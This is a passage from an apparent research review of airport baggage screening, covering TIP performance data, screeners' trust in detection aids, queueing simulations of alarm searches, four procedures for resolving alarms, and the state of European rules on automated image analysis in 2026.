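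At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the average screener saw 345 TIP events in half a year, and a little over 60% of the stored items were bombs. If the system did add frames to 80% of projected bombs, each screener would face about 170 true alarms and 43 unmarked bombs in that time. If these responses were as reliable as ordinary TIP scores, 170 true alarms might be enough for a rough comparison of how often screeners dismiss them, but 43 unmarked bombs would be too few to compare omission errors.

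TIP can also encourage misplaced trust. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contained no projection. They recommend frequent covert tests partly for this reason.

Checked-baggage screening offers a better model. Hofer and Schwaninger also studied 74 screeners whose system inserted stored images of whole bags, half of them harmless, so it could record false alarms as well as hits. One month of data gave a correlation of .70 between hit rates on odd and even days. This method did not suit cabin baggage because screeners could see the passengers and their bags. Screeners in remote rooms can see neither, so an airport with such a room could insert stored bags with frames in known places and measure how screeners on duty respond to true alarms, false alarms and misses.

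### Long sessions and busy periods

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, used TIP to test whether screeners could safely work for longer than the 20 minutes that European rules allow. They randomly assigned screeners at an international airport either to keep to that limit or to inspect images for up to an hour, stopping earlier if they felt tired, and followed them for four months. Both groups worked in a remote room. The analysis covered nearly 437,000 images and the 41 screeners who completed at least eight sessions.

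| | Up to 60 minutes (22 screeners) | Usual limit (19 screeners) |
|---|---|---|
| Average session | 34.7 minutes | 20.8 minutes |
| TIP hit rate | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Bags sent to search | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| Time per image | 3.6 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

The last three differences were not statistically significant. Within the longer sessions, the hit rate held steady when the flow of bags was low or average, but fell over time when the flow was high. The published coefficients imply a drop from about 84% to 81% for each standard deviation of extra time when the flow was one standard deviation above average. Screeners also became quicker and sent slightly fewer bags to search.

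Buser and colleagues explain this as a way of saving effort. They suggest that tired or busy screeners speed up and become more willing to answer "no threat", while their ability to tell threats from harmless objects stays the same. The researchers could not confirm this because they had no false-alarm rate.

Such a shift would make it harder to infer trust from an alarm log. Where screeners resolve alarms on screen, they might dismiss more of them during a busy hour even if their opinion of the aid had not changed. They might instead dismiss fewer, since Buser and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied more on automation when they had more to do. The field study did not report responses to alarms, so we cannot tell from it which tendency is stronger.

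The effects of workload were small. High load affected only about 15% of images, and differences between screeners explained about five times as much of the variation in hits as time, workload, time of day and date combined. An airport might therefore reduce misses more by helping its weaker screeners than by managing the flow of bags. The freedom to stop early may have protected screeners' performance, so a fixed 60-minute session could produce worse results.

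### Remote rooms and advice from colleagues

A simulator is more like a remote screening room than a checkpoint, where conveyor belts, announcements and waiting passengers can distract screeners. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) compared the two workplaces at a European airport, using 642,035 TIP images seen by 1,482 screeners over two years. All the screeners had worked in both places, so differences in ability between them could not easily explain any difference in performance between the two.

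Screeners found more projected items in the remote room, where the odds of a hit were about 11% higher than at the checkpoint. If the hit rate at the checkpoint were 85%, for example, the remote rate would be about 86%. Latscha and colleagues also report longer processing times in the remote room. The hit rate again fell with time, and fell faster when screeners were busy, but these effects were small compared with the differences between individual screeners.

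Testing screeners in a quiet simulator therefore probably causes only a small error in estimates of detection. The error may be larger in estimates of how screeners respond to alarms, because a screener beside a queue has an immediate reason to avoid another search. Latscha and colleagues cite earlier field research in which long queues made screeners work faster. Their own data did not include false-alarm rates, so they could not tell whether remote screeners were better at recognising threats or just more willing to report them.

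Screeners on duty can also ask for help. Levi Swann and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology used video and eye tracking to observe 39 screeners during normal work at an Australian international airport. According to a 2024 news report in Passenger Terminal Today, *Researchers find visual inspection experience is essential*, screeners changed how the image looked and talked to other staff when deciding whether an object was a threat. Less experienced screeners did more of this, and beginners seemed to need about six months on the job to work like experienced ones.

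This suggests that newer screeners lose more of their usual support in a simulator than experienced screeners do. The news report does not say how often screeners asked for advice, whether the advice was right, or whether the machines had an aid. The six-month figure also comes from comparing groups with different amounts of experience. Some screeners who struggled may have left the job, which would make the experienced groups look better.

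### Trials of aids at airports

A trial at a working checkpoint could show how screeners respond to an aid under all these conditions at once, but published accounts contain few results. Airport Improvement's *S&T Funded Weapons-Detection Algorithm Studied at Las Vegas International Airport* (2022) describes a two-week study by the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA). The software, made by Leidos, marked possible guns, knives and other prohibited items on CT scans. Officers still reviewed every image, with the software as a second check.

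The TSA wanted officers' feedback and an assessment of the proposed way of working. Airport Improvement mentions "encouraging preliminary results", but these came from a review of the software's development. The account gives no hit, false-alarm or dismissal rates, and does not report what the officers thought of the aid.

Two weeks would have been too short to measure much without TIP or many planned tests. The European airport in the 2025 study by Buser and colleagues averaged fewer than six covert tests a week across its cabin-baggage checkpoints. At that rate, a two-week trial would include about 11 tests, far too few to compare results with and without an aid. The Las Vegas study tested the software's advice while officers still reviewed every image, but the long-term aim was for them to review fewer. Officers who found the frames helpful might still be wrong to trust the software with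 bags whose images nobody reviews.

Other projects collected relevant data but did not publish the results that matter here. The airport studied by Buser and colleagues tested several new screening systems during the four years, but the researchers excluded the data from those tests. *Enhancing Human Performance at the Airport Security Checkpoint* (Kudrick and Speed, 2015) describes a TSA and Sandia National Laboratories project in which 187 officers at six airports inspected images for two hours. The officers worked at the checkpoint, but on an emulator that showed stored bag images and reproduced the machine's alarm boxes.

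The officers had to clear any box before deciding about the bag, and the system recorded their actions and eye movements. The researchers knew which bags contained threats, so they could have calculated how often officers cleared true and false alarms. The slides describe the data but do not report these rates. They list whether boxes "assist or distract" officers as a question for future research.

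The field studies by Buser, Latscha and their colleagues do not report how often screeners on duty dismiss alarms either, and CASRA's publication list includes no title about such data. Airports and regulators may have unpublished figures. Canada's current test of an alarm-only workflow would help fill this gap if CATSA published officers' responses to true and false alarms separately.

### Signallers who have used one system for years

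Railway signalling gives some idea of how operators regard automation they have used for years. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) studied 21 British signallers with at least five years' experience of Automated Route Setting. This system uses the timetable to set routes for trains and decides which late train should go first. Signallers watch it and can set a route themselves, block the automation on one section of track, or turn it off.

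A researcher observed signallers at eight workstations for 90 minutes at a time and recorded their activity every five seconds. On average, they spent 48% of the time monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on things unrelated to signalling. These shares varied widely even between people who handled almost the same trains at the same workstation. The signallers then rated 19 statements about the system, such as "I understand how ARS works".

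Signallers who rarely intervened trusted the system more than those who intervened often. They also agreed more strongly that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. The two groups did not differ in how they rated its competence, and none of the ratings was related to how much time signallers spent monitoring. Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding may matter more than competence once a system is reliable and its operators are well trained.

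The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The main comparisons involved about 13 people, and "high" and "low" were relative only to the two other observations at the same workstation. Nine of the 57 possible comparisons between 19 statements and three kinds of behaviour were significant, and chance alone would produce about three. Seven of the nine concerned intervention, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the whole pattern, but the statements overlap, so the seven results are not independent. One signaller also behaved very differently on two days when the workstation was running smoothly, so a single observation may not capture a person's habits.

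Even so, trust was related to behaviour here, unlike in the 2022 simulator experiment, where it predicted neither compliance nor reliance among the 59 screeners. One likely reason is that an intervention replaces the automation's decision, whereas compliance also includes threats the screener would have reported without the aid.

The signallers had long experience with the system, but their overall trust in it was neutral. Most considered it less competent than themselves, yet only one chose not to use it during an observation. They all agreed that it performed well in normal conditions and strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption. This is close to what Lee and See mean by specific trust, which varies with the circumstances. But Balfe and colleagues did not follow anyone over time or include beginners, so they cannot show that experience produced this attitude.

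Like screeners, signallers do safety-critical work after long training and can overrule a machine they use every day. However, signallers can watch what happens after the system chooses a route, and they regularly see it handle disruption badly. Screeners seldom get such feedback. Experience should therefore teach signallers much more about when to trust their system than it teaches screeners about theirs. The railway study supports explaining to screeners how an aid works, but it is weak evidence that experienced screeners will have well-calibrated trust.

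### From simulator to service

Researchers have studied threat prevalence, or how often threats appear, more directly than any other difference between simulator and service. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, reports an experiment in which 71 screeners worked without an aid in two one-hour sessions. Threats appeared in 12.5% of images in one session and 50% in the other. When threats were more common, screeners found more of them and also stopped more harmless bags.

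The researchers told screeners beforehand how common threats would be, but the screeners' readiness to report a threat still shifted between the first and second 20 minutes, then held steady. Evidently, they had to experience the prevalence as well as hear about it. Screeners in an hour-long simulator test may therefore adapt to the simulator's threat prevalence, even if they arrive with habits from the checkpoint.

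The experiment also showed a problem with d′, which was higher when threats were rarer. Buser considers it implausible that screeners became better at the task just because there was less to find. The formula for d′ assumes that threats and harmless bags vary equally in how suspicious they look, whereas the results suggested that harmless bags vary only about 0.65 times as much. An alternative measure, dₐ, allows for this difference:

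dₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × (z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate))

Here s is the ratio of the two spreads, 0.65. A screener with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has a dₐ of 2.51 and a d′ of 2.56. If the same screener becomes more cautious about stopping bags, and the hit rate falls to 78% and the false-alarm rate to 2%, dₐ hardly changes, at 2.50, but d′ rises to 2.83. If researchers compared a simulator with a checkpoint by d′, the screeners at the checkpoint could seem more capable when they were only more reluctant to report threats.

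Most of the other differences are harder to correct for, because researchers have seldom measured them with an aid in use:

| Condition | Simulator | Service | Likely error in simulator results | Measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Often 12.5–50% of images contain a prohibited item | About 2–4%, including tests | Too many alarms followed and too many threats found | Partly: Buser compared 12.5% with 50%, without an aid |
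| Feedback | Practice with answers, and often the aid's error rates | Searches reveal false alarms; wrongly cleared bags rarely come to light | Too much trust in alarms and too little in their absence | No field measurement of its effect on trust |
| Time pressure | A time limit, but no queue | Queues and busy periods | Too many threats found; effect on responses to alarms unclear | Yes for TIP hits, but not for responses to alarms |
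| Colleagues | Screeners decide alone | Screeners can ask for advice | Unclear, because advice may correct a mistake or spread it | Swann observed consultation, but its effect on the use of aids is unknown |
| Rules | Usually free to dismiss alarms, with no bags to open | Some alarms require a search; others leave the choice to screeners | Too few true alarms acted on where a search is compulsory; otherwise unclear | In simulators, but not in the field studies |
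| Experience with the aid | About an hour with a simulated aid | Months or years with one machine | Unclear, because screeners may learn its mistakes or learn to ignore it | Not for screeners; the railway study is a distant comparison |

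## Who should resolve the alarm: checkpoint simulations and procedures

An airport may never learn which screeners dismiss true alarms, but it can prevent all such dismissals by searching every bag that triggers an alarm. How practical this is depends mainly on how many false alarms the machines give and how long each search takes. Testing this on real passengers would be slow and expensive, so researchers have simulated checkpoints on computers.

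### Simulating a checkpoint

Sterchi and Schwaninger (2016), in *A first simulation on optimizing EDS for cabin baggage screening regarding throughput*, used a discrete event simulation to model a checkpoint equipped with an explosives detection aid (EDSCB). This kind of simulation works through events in sequence, such as a bag's arrival, inspection and search, and each event changes what can happen next. It can therefore capture knock-on effects that a spreadsheet of averages would miss. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018) gives the example of a single explosive trace test, which slows the checkpoint only if it takes staff away from hand searches and bags start to pile up.

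Sterchi and Schwaninger took their inputs from an experiment on how screeners work with an aid and from an analysis of the work at a checkpoint. They varied the aid's false-alarm rate (15 levels, plus a baseline with no aid), the screeners' experience (three groups) and the time needed for a trace test (three durations). These combine to make 144 conditions, but CASRA reports 192, so one factor probably had another level. They ran each condition 200 times for one simulated hour, or 38,400 hours in all. A live trial of the same length at one checkpoint would take about six years.

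The simulations in CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021) indicated that existing staff could test every alarmed bag for traces without slowing the checkpoint if the false-alarm rate was around 5%. CASRA considers it impractical to send 20% of bags to secondary search, but does not say where between 5% and 20% the limit lies.

*Effects of baggage volume and alarm rate on airport security* (2016) reports another simulation that supports the general point. In it, the alarm rate strongly affected both the number of passengers a checkpoint could handle and the time they took to get through. Baggage volume had no effect on the number of passengers and only a moderate effect on the time.

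### From false alarms to queues

If staff search every alarmed bag, 1,000 harmless bags lead to 50 searches at a false-alarm rate of 5% and 200 searches at 20%. The delay grows much more than fourfold, because a queue stays short until staff are almost fully occupied and then lengthens quickly. Suppose the 1,000 bags arrive over five hours and one officer handles all the alarmed ones, taking two minutes on average. If bags arrive at random and search times vary widely (following an exponential distribution), queueing theory gives the long-run average wait before a search begins:

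average wait = u ÷ (1 − u) × average search time

Here u is the share of the officer's time that searches take up.

| False-alarm rate | Searches | Total search time | Share of officer's time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 100 minutes | 33% | 1 minute |
| 10% | 100 | 200 minutes | 67% | 4 minutes |
| 14% | 140 | 280 minutes | 93% | 28 minutes |
| 20% | 200 | 400 minutes | 133% | Keeps growing |

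At 20%, the officer has 400 minutes of work to do in 300 minutes, and about 50 bags are still waiting at the end. Adding a second officer or cutting the test from two minutes to one would reduce the load to 67%. So "impractical" here means expensive rather than impossible, and the limit depends on staffing and test speed.

These searches also add to those that screeners already request. At the airport where Buser and colleagues tested longer sessions, screeners who kept to the usual limit sent 12% of bags to search. If an explosives aid raised alarms independently of the screeners' decisions, searches would rise from 120 per 1,000 bags to about 164 at a false-alarm rate of 5% and about 296 at 20%. A checkpoint whose search staff are already busy could struggle even at the 5% rate.

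A simulation's accuracy also depends on how well it represents staff behaviour. CASRA points out that security staff sometimes depart from the official process because they have found an easier way, which causes problems if the model doesn't include it. For a later model, Wyssenbach, Sterchi and Schwaninger analysed videos of a Swiss checkpoint, interviewed screeners while observing them, and compared the model's predictions with real measurements. They used the model to study risk-based and unpredictable screening, so it doesn't directly check the 5% figure. CASRA has since developed another program for comparing checkpoints, the Airport Checkpoint Effectiveness Simulation, which it described in its *News & Newsletter* in July 2024.

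### Four procedures compared

Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 bags contain a test explosive. Like Aid B in the earlier example, the aid marks 80% of those bags and 5% of the harmless ones. The screener finds 70% of explosives and 10% of harmless bags suspicious, with or without a frame. Suppose also that a screener told to send every bag that triggers an alarm to search ignores the instruction for one alarm in ten and goes by the image instead.

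| Procedure | Can the screener dismiss a true alarm? | Can the screener catch an unmarked threat? | Explosives found | Needless searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screener may dismiss alarms | Yes | Yes | 70 | 990 |
| Screener must send every alarmed bag | Only by breaking the rule | Yes | 92 | 1,391 |
| Machine sends every alarmed bag | No | Yes | 94 | 1,436 |
| Screener sees only alarmed images and may dismiss them | Yes | No | 56 | 50 |

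The rates are invented, and the figures assume that the aid and the screener make their mistakes independently. The 70 in the top row is for a screener who always decides by the image. A screener who gave the frames some weight would find more.

On-screen alarm resolution, in the top row, removes neither kind of trust failure. It leaves everything to the screener's judgement, and its advantage is that a good screener can clear false alarms without a search. Most of the evidence that screeners also clear true ones comes from simulators, but an old American trial tested this at a working airport. In 1995 the US Federal Aviation Administration began trying out a computed tomography (CT) scanner for checked baggage at San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila. The National Academies' *Baseline Characteristics of Explosives-Detection Systems Based on X-ray-Computed Tomography* gives the San Francisco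 results as percentages of the certification requirements, because the actual rates are classified:

| | Detection rate, relative to requirement | False-alarm rate, relative to requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 102% | 150% |
| Machine and operator | 89% | 5% |

If operators could clear alarms but not add any, they dismissed about 13% of the true alarms and 97% of the false ones. This is much better than in the 2022 simulator experiment, where screeners dismissed 42–54% of true alarms and 87–92% of false ones. But the trial used only 131 test bags, so the 13% is at most about 17 dismissals. The tests were also open, and staff who know they are being tested may take more care. Operators also reduced detection in blind tests at San Francisco and Atlanta, but the National Academies do not say by how much.

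On-screen resolution was also slow, averaging 50 seconds per alarm in the first open test. This slowness and the many false alarms together limited the flow of bags. An airport that chooses this procedure to avoid queues should therefore count the time screeners spend examining alarms as well as the searches saved.

Certification may not reveal the loss of true alarms. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory notes that US specifications for explosives detection systems covered automatic detection and did not test the people who worked at later levels of screening. A machine could therefore meet the standard even if it fell below that standard when combined with its operators, as happened at San Francisco.

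### The case for taking the decision away from screeners

Instructing screeners to send every alarmed bag to search stops them from dismissing alarms, provided they comply. In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Huegli and colleagues advise giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond when the positive predictive value (PPV) is below .5. In its 2021 newsletter, CASRA goes further and recommends instructing them to send all alarmed bags to secondary screening.

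Screeners follow fewer alarms when most are false, and some of the alarms they ignore are true. The researchers therefore want to make searches mandatory when the PPV is low, because that is when screeners are most likely to choose wrongly. The cost rule would not support requiring searches only at a low PPV, since a lower PPV makes each search less worthwhile. The advice makes sense only if the airport has already decided that a missed bomb is bad enough to justify the searches.

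The advice also conflicts with the simulations when an aid has a false-alarm rate of 20%. Because such an aid has a low PPV, the advice is to search every bag it marks, but the checkpoint cannot cope with that many searches. One solution is to set the machine to alarm less readily. The 60% aid in the 2020 experiment had a false-alarm rate of 5%, so staff could search every bag it marked and would stop 60 of every 100 explosives. The 86% aid would mark 86, but if screeners dismissed half of those true alarms, as they did with the harder explosives, only 43 would reach a search. Even if screeners also found all 14 explosives that the 86% aid left unmarked, the total would be only 57, so the less sensitive aid would provide more security.

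According to earlier research cited by CASRA, clear instructions help prevent a cry-wolf effect. But Hättenschwiler and colleagues did not test such an instruction, so their experiments don't show how well it would work with screeners. Screeners could also break the rule, and might do so when the queue is long. In the BEMOSA survey, 40% of airport staff said they would break protocol to get the job done.

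An automated decision doesn't depend on screeners following the aid's advice. In *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, Hättenschwiler and colleagues conclude that airports should consider it in place of on-screen resolution, because it gave better detection for only slightly more false alarms. Together with the simulations, this makes a good case for an automated decision when the aid's false-alarm rate is near 5%. However, the detection result and the simulations come from different kinds of study, and no published trial has measured detection and queues together at a working checkpoint.

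The most obvious objection is cost. The National Research Council's *Quantifying the Risk of False Alarms with Airport Screening of Checked Baggage* notes that inspecting by hand every bag that sets off a false alarm makes screening much more expensive. The procedure may also shift distrust of the alarm from the screener to the officer who searches the bag, who will also almost never find a bomb and has the same reason to expect the next alarm to be false. A trace detector gives an independent reading, but the reading depends on how carefully the officer takes the sample. The simulator experiments end with the screener's click, so they can't show whether searches become careless.

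If the aid miscues, framing the wrong part of the image, an automated decision still stops the bag, but a trace test for explosives won't find a knife elsewhere in it. Somebody still has to look at the rest of the image or open the bag.

The most serious objection to automated decisions is that they do nothing about the threats the machine misses. CASRA replies that screeners should still inspect every image for explosives as well as for guns and knives, whichever procedure the airport uses. In the example, this adds 14 explosives to the 80 that the machine sends to search. It also accounts for about 940 of the 1,436 needless searches, or 67 for each extra explosive, compared with about six for each explosive that the machine marks. The screener's inspection is the only protection against the machine's misses, but the number of needless searches it causes helps to explain why the industry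 would like to do without it.

### Showing screeners only the alarmed images

Under alarm-only viewing, screeners see only the images the aid marks, so they cannot search unmarked images carelessly. But the procedure then trusts the aid completely whenever it gives no alarm. If screeners may also dismiss alarms, a threat gets through whenever either the aid or the screener fails to recognise it. In the example, 56 explosives are found, fewer than the 70 the same screener would find without the aid.

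To find as many explosives as without the aid, the screener would have to accept 70 of the 80 true alarms, or 88%. That may be achievable, because one in seven of the images shown would contain a test explosive, instead of one in 100, and screeners in Buser's experiment found more threats when threats were more common. If staff had to search every alarmed bag, they would find all 80 explosives and make 495 needless searches, but the explosives the machine missed would still get through.

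In Europe, the alarms that screeners could dismiss would mostly be for guns and knives, since explosives alarms generally require a second screening method. Screeners are also better at recognising guns than explosives, so the figure of 56 may be too pessimistic for guns.

A further objection is that screeners who view only the images that trigger an alarm would lose practice at searching an image when nothing has told them where to look, which they would need to do again if the software failed. They would not necessarily view fewer images each, since an airport that showed screeners only a tenth of the images might also employ a tenth as many screeners. Goh's students did better than a control group after losing their aid, but they had seen every image while they had it. Regular computer-based training could replace some of the lost practice. None of the studies described here followed screeners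 who had moved to alarm-only viewing, so the size of the problem is unknown.

Smiths Detection's *Next major advance in checkpoint security* describes a partial remedy: also showing screeners a random selection of unalarmed images. The company expects the highest of Europe's three standards for APIDS to combine alarm-only viewing with 10% random alarms. If that means one in ten unalarmed bags, screeners in the example would see about 940 extra images, which would include only two of the 20 explosives that the aid had missed. Random alarms could still preserve skill and keep screeners alert, but they would also lower the share of viewed images that contain a threat from 14% to about 5%, which might make screeners quicker to dismiss all of them.

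Smiths Detection calls alarm-only viewing "well proven" for checked baggage, where European standards have allowed it for years. The company sells such systems, and its page gives no detection figures. It acknowledges that cabin baggage is more complex to screen because passengers can reach weapons in it during the flight. Success with checked baggage would be evidence about how well software detects explosives, not guns and knives.

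### What regulators allow in late 2026

European law allowed software to clear images before APIDS existed as a legal category. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) required a screener to view each X-ray or explosives-detection image unless "auto clear software" analysed it. The 2023 amendment replaced auto clear software with APIDS and restricted the exemption to explosives-detection equipment, so a screener must now view every image from an ordinary X-ray machine. The amended regulation remains in force, and the European Commission lists a consolidated version dated 22 March 2026.

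Under the amendment, an airport that added APIDS to an EDSCB installed before July 2023 would lose the right to resolve explosives alarms on screen and would have to screen every bag with such an alarm again. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, that would mean 200 further checks per 1,000 harmless bags, which is a strong reason not to add the software. The problem has been mostly theoretical so far, because the only two APIDS on ECAC's July 2026 list run on CT machines.

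European Commission rules allow airports to install new APIDS only if the equipment has an "EU Stamp" or the stamp is pending. According to ECAC, equipment that passes its tests automatically becomes eligible for the stamp, but each state still decides whether to approve it. National approval can come first. SeeTrue (2026) reports that its software received Dutch certification in April 2025, months before ECAC listed it.

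It is less clear than the trade press suggests whether these approvals already permit alarm-only viewing. Smiths Detection (2026) announced that meeting Standard 1 "clears the way for alarm-only screening", and Bielby reported that the product was approved for such workflows. But an earlier company page linked alarm-only viewing to Standard 3 and to C4, a future class of explosives-detection equipment. ECAC lists both products under Standard 1 and does not mention alarm-only viewing. The statements may be compatible, since Smiths Detection described a gradual move in which lower standards require more random alarms. The published regulation lets APIDS replace the screener's view without distinguishing between standards, and leaves the details to a separate decision that the Commission has not published.

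No European regulator or airport appears to have announced that it routinely releases cabin bags unseen under these rules. Canada's alarm-only workflow is still at the test stage. The US TSA joined ECAC's testing programme as an associated authority in June 2025, which lets it help evaluate equipment but does not approve any product for American checkpoints. The TSA does not appear to have published an approval of alarm-only viewing, or of APIDS for routine use.

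Explosives aids are much better established. In 2018 Hättenschwiler and colleagues wrote that most countries had not yet introduced EDSCB on a wide scale. By 2021 CASRA reported that most countries used it with an automated decision. The ECAC list of tested equipment now includes many configurations at the C2 and C3 standards. Airports have also ordered CT machines in large numbers. Munich was to receive 60, according to AviationPros' *3D Cabin Bag Scanners To Transform Security Screening at Munich Airport* (2023).

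Whether searching every alarmed bag is practical will depend largely on the false-alarm rates of these CT machines, but the public figures are poor. CASRA's expectation of rates "possibly below 5%" was based on what airports and manufacturers had said, and ECAC's lists give the standard each machine meets but no error rates. For APIDS, the makers CASRA surveyed in 2023 reported rates from almost 0% to 10%. If an explosives aid and an APIDS each alarmed independently on 5% of harmless bags, nearly 10% of those bags would trigger at least one alarm, although European screeners could resolve the APIDS alarms on screen.

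False-alarm rates may also be higher at checkpoints than in tests. The scanner in the San Francisco trial had a false-alarm rate of 90% of the certification limit in the laboratory and 150% on passengers' bags. The same proportional increase would raise a 5% rate to about 8.3%, or 83 searches per 1,000 harmless bags. An airport can check its rate in the machine's log before changing its procedure. Because almost every alarm is false, the share of all bags that trigger an alarm is very close to the false-alarm rate.
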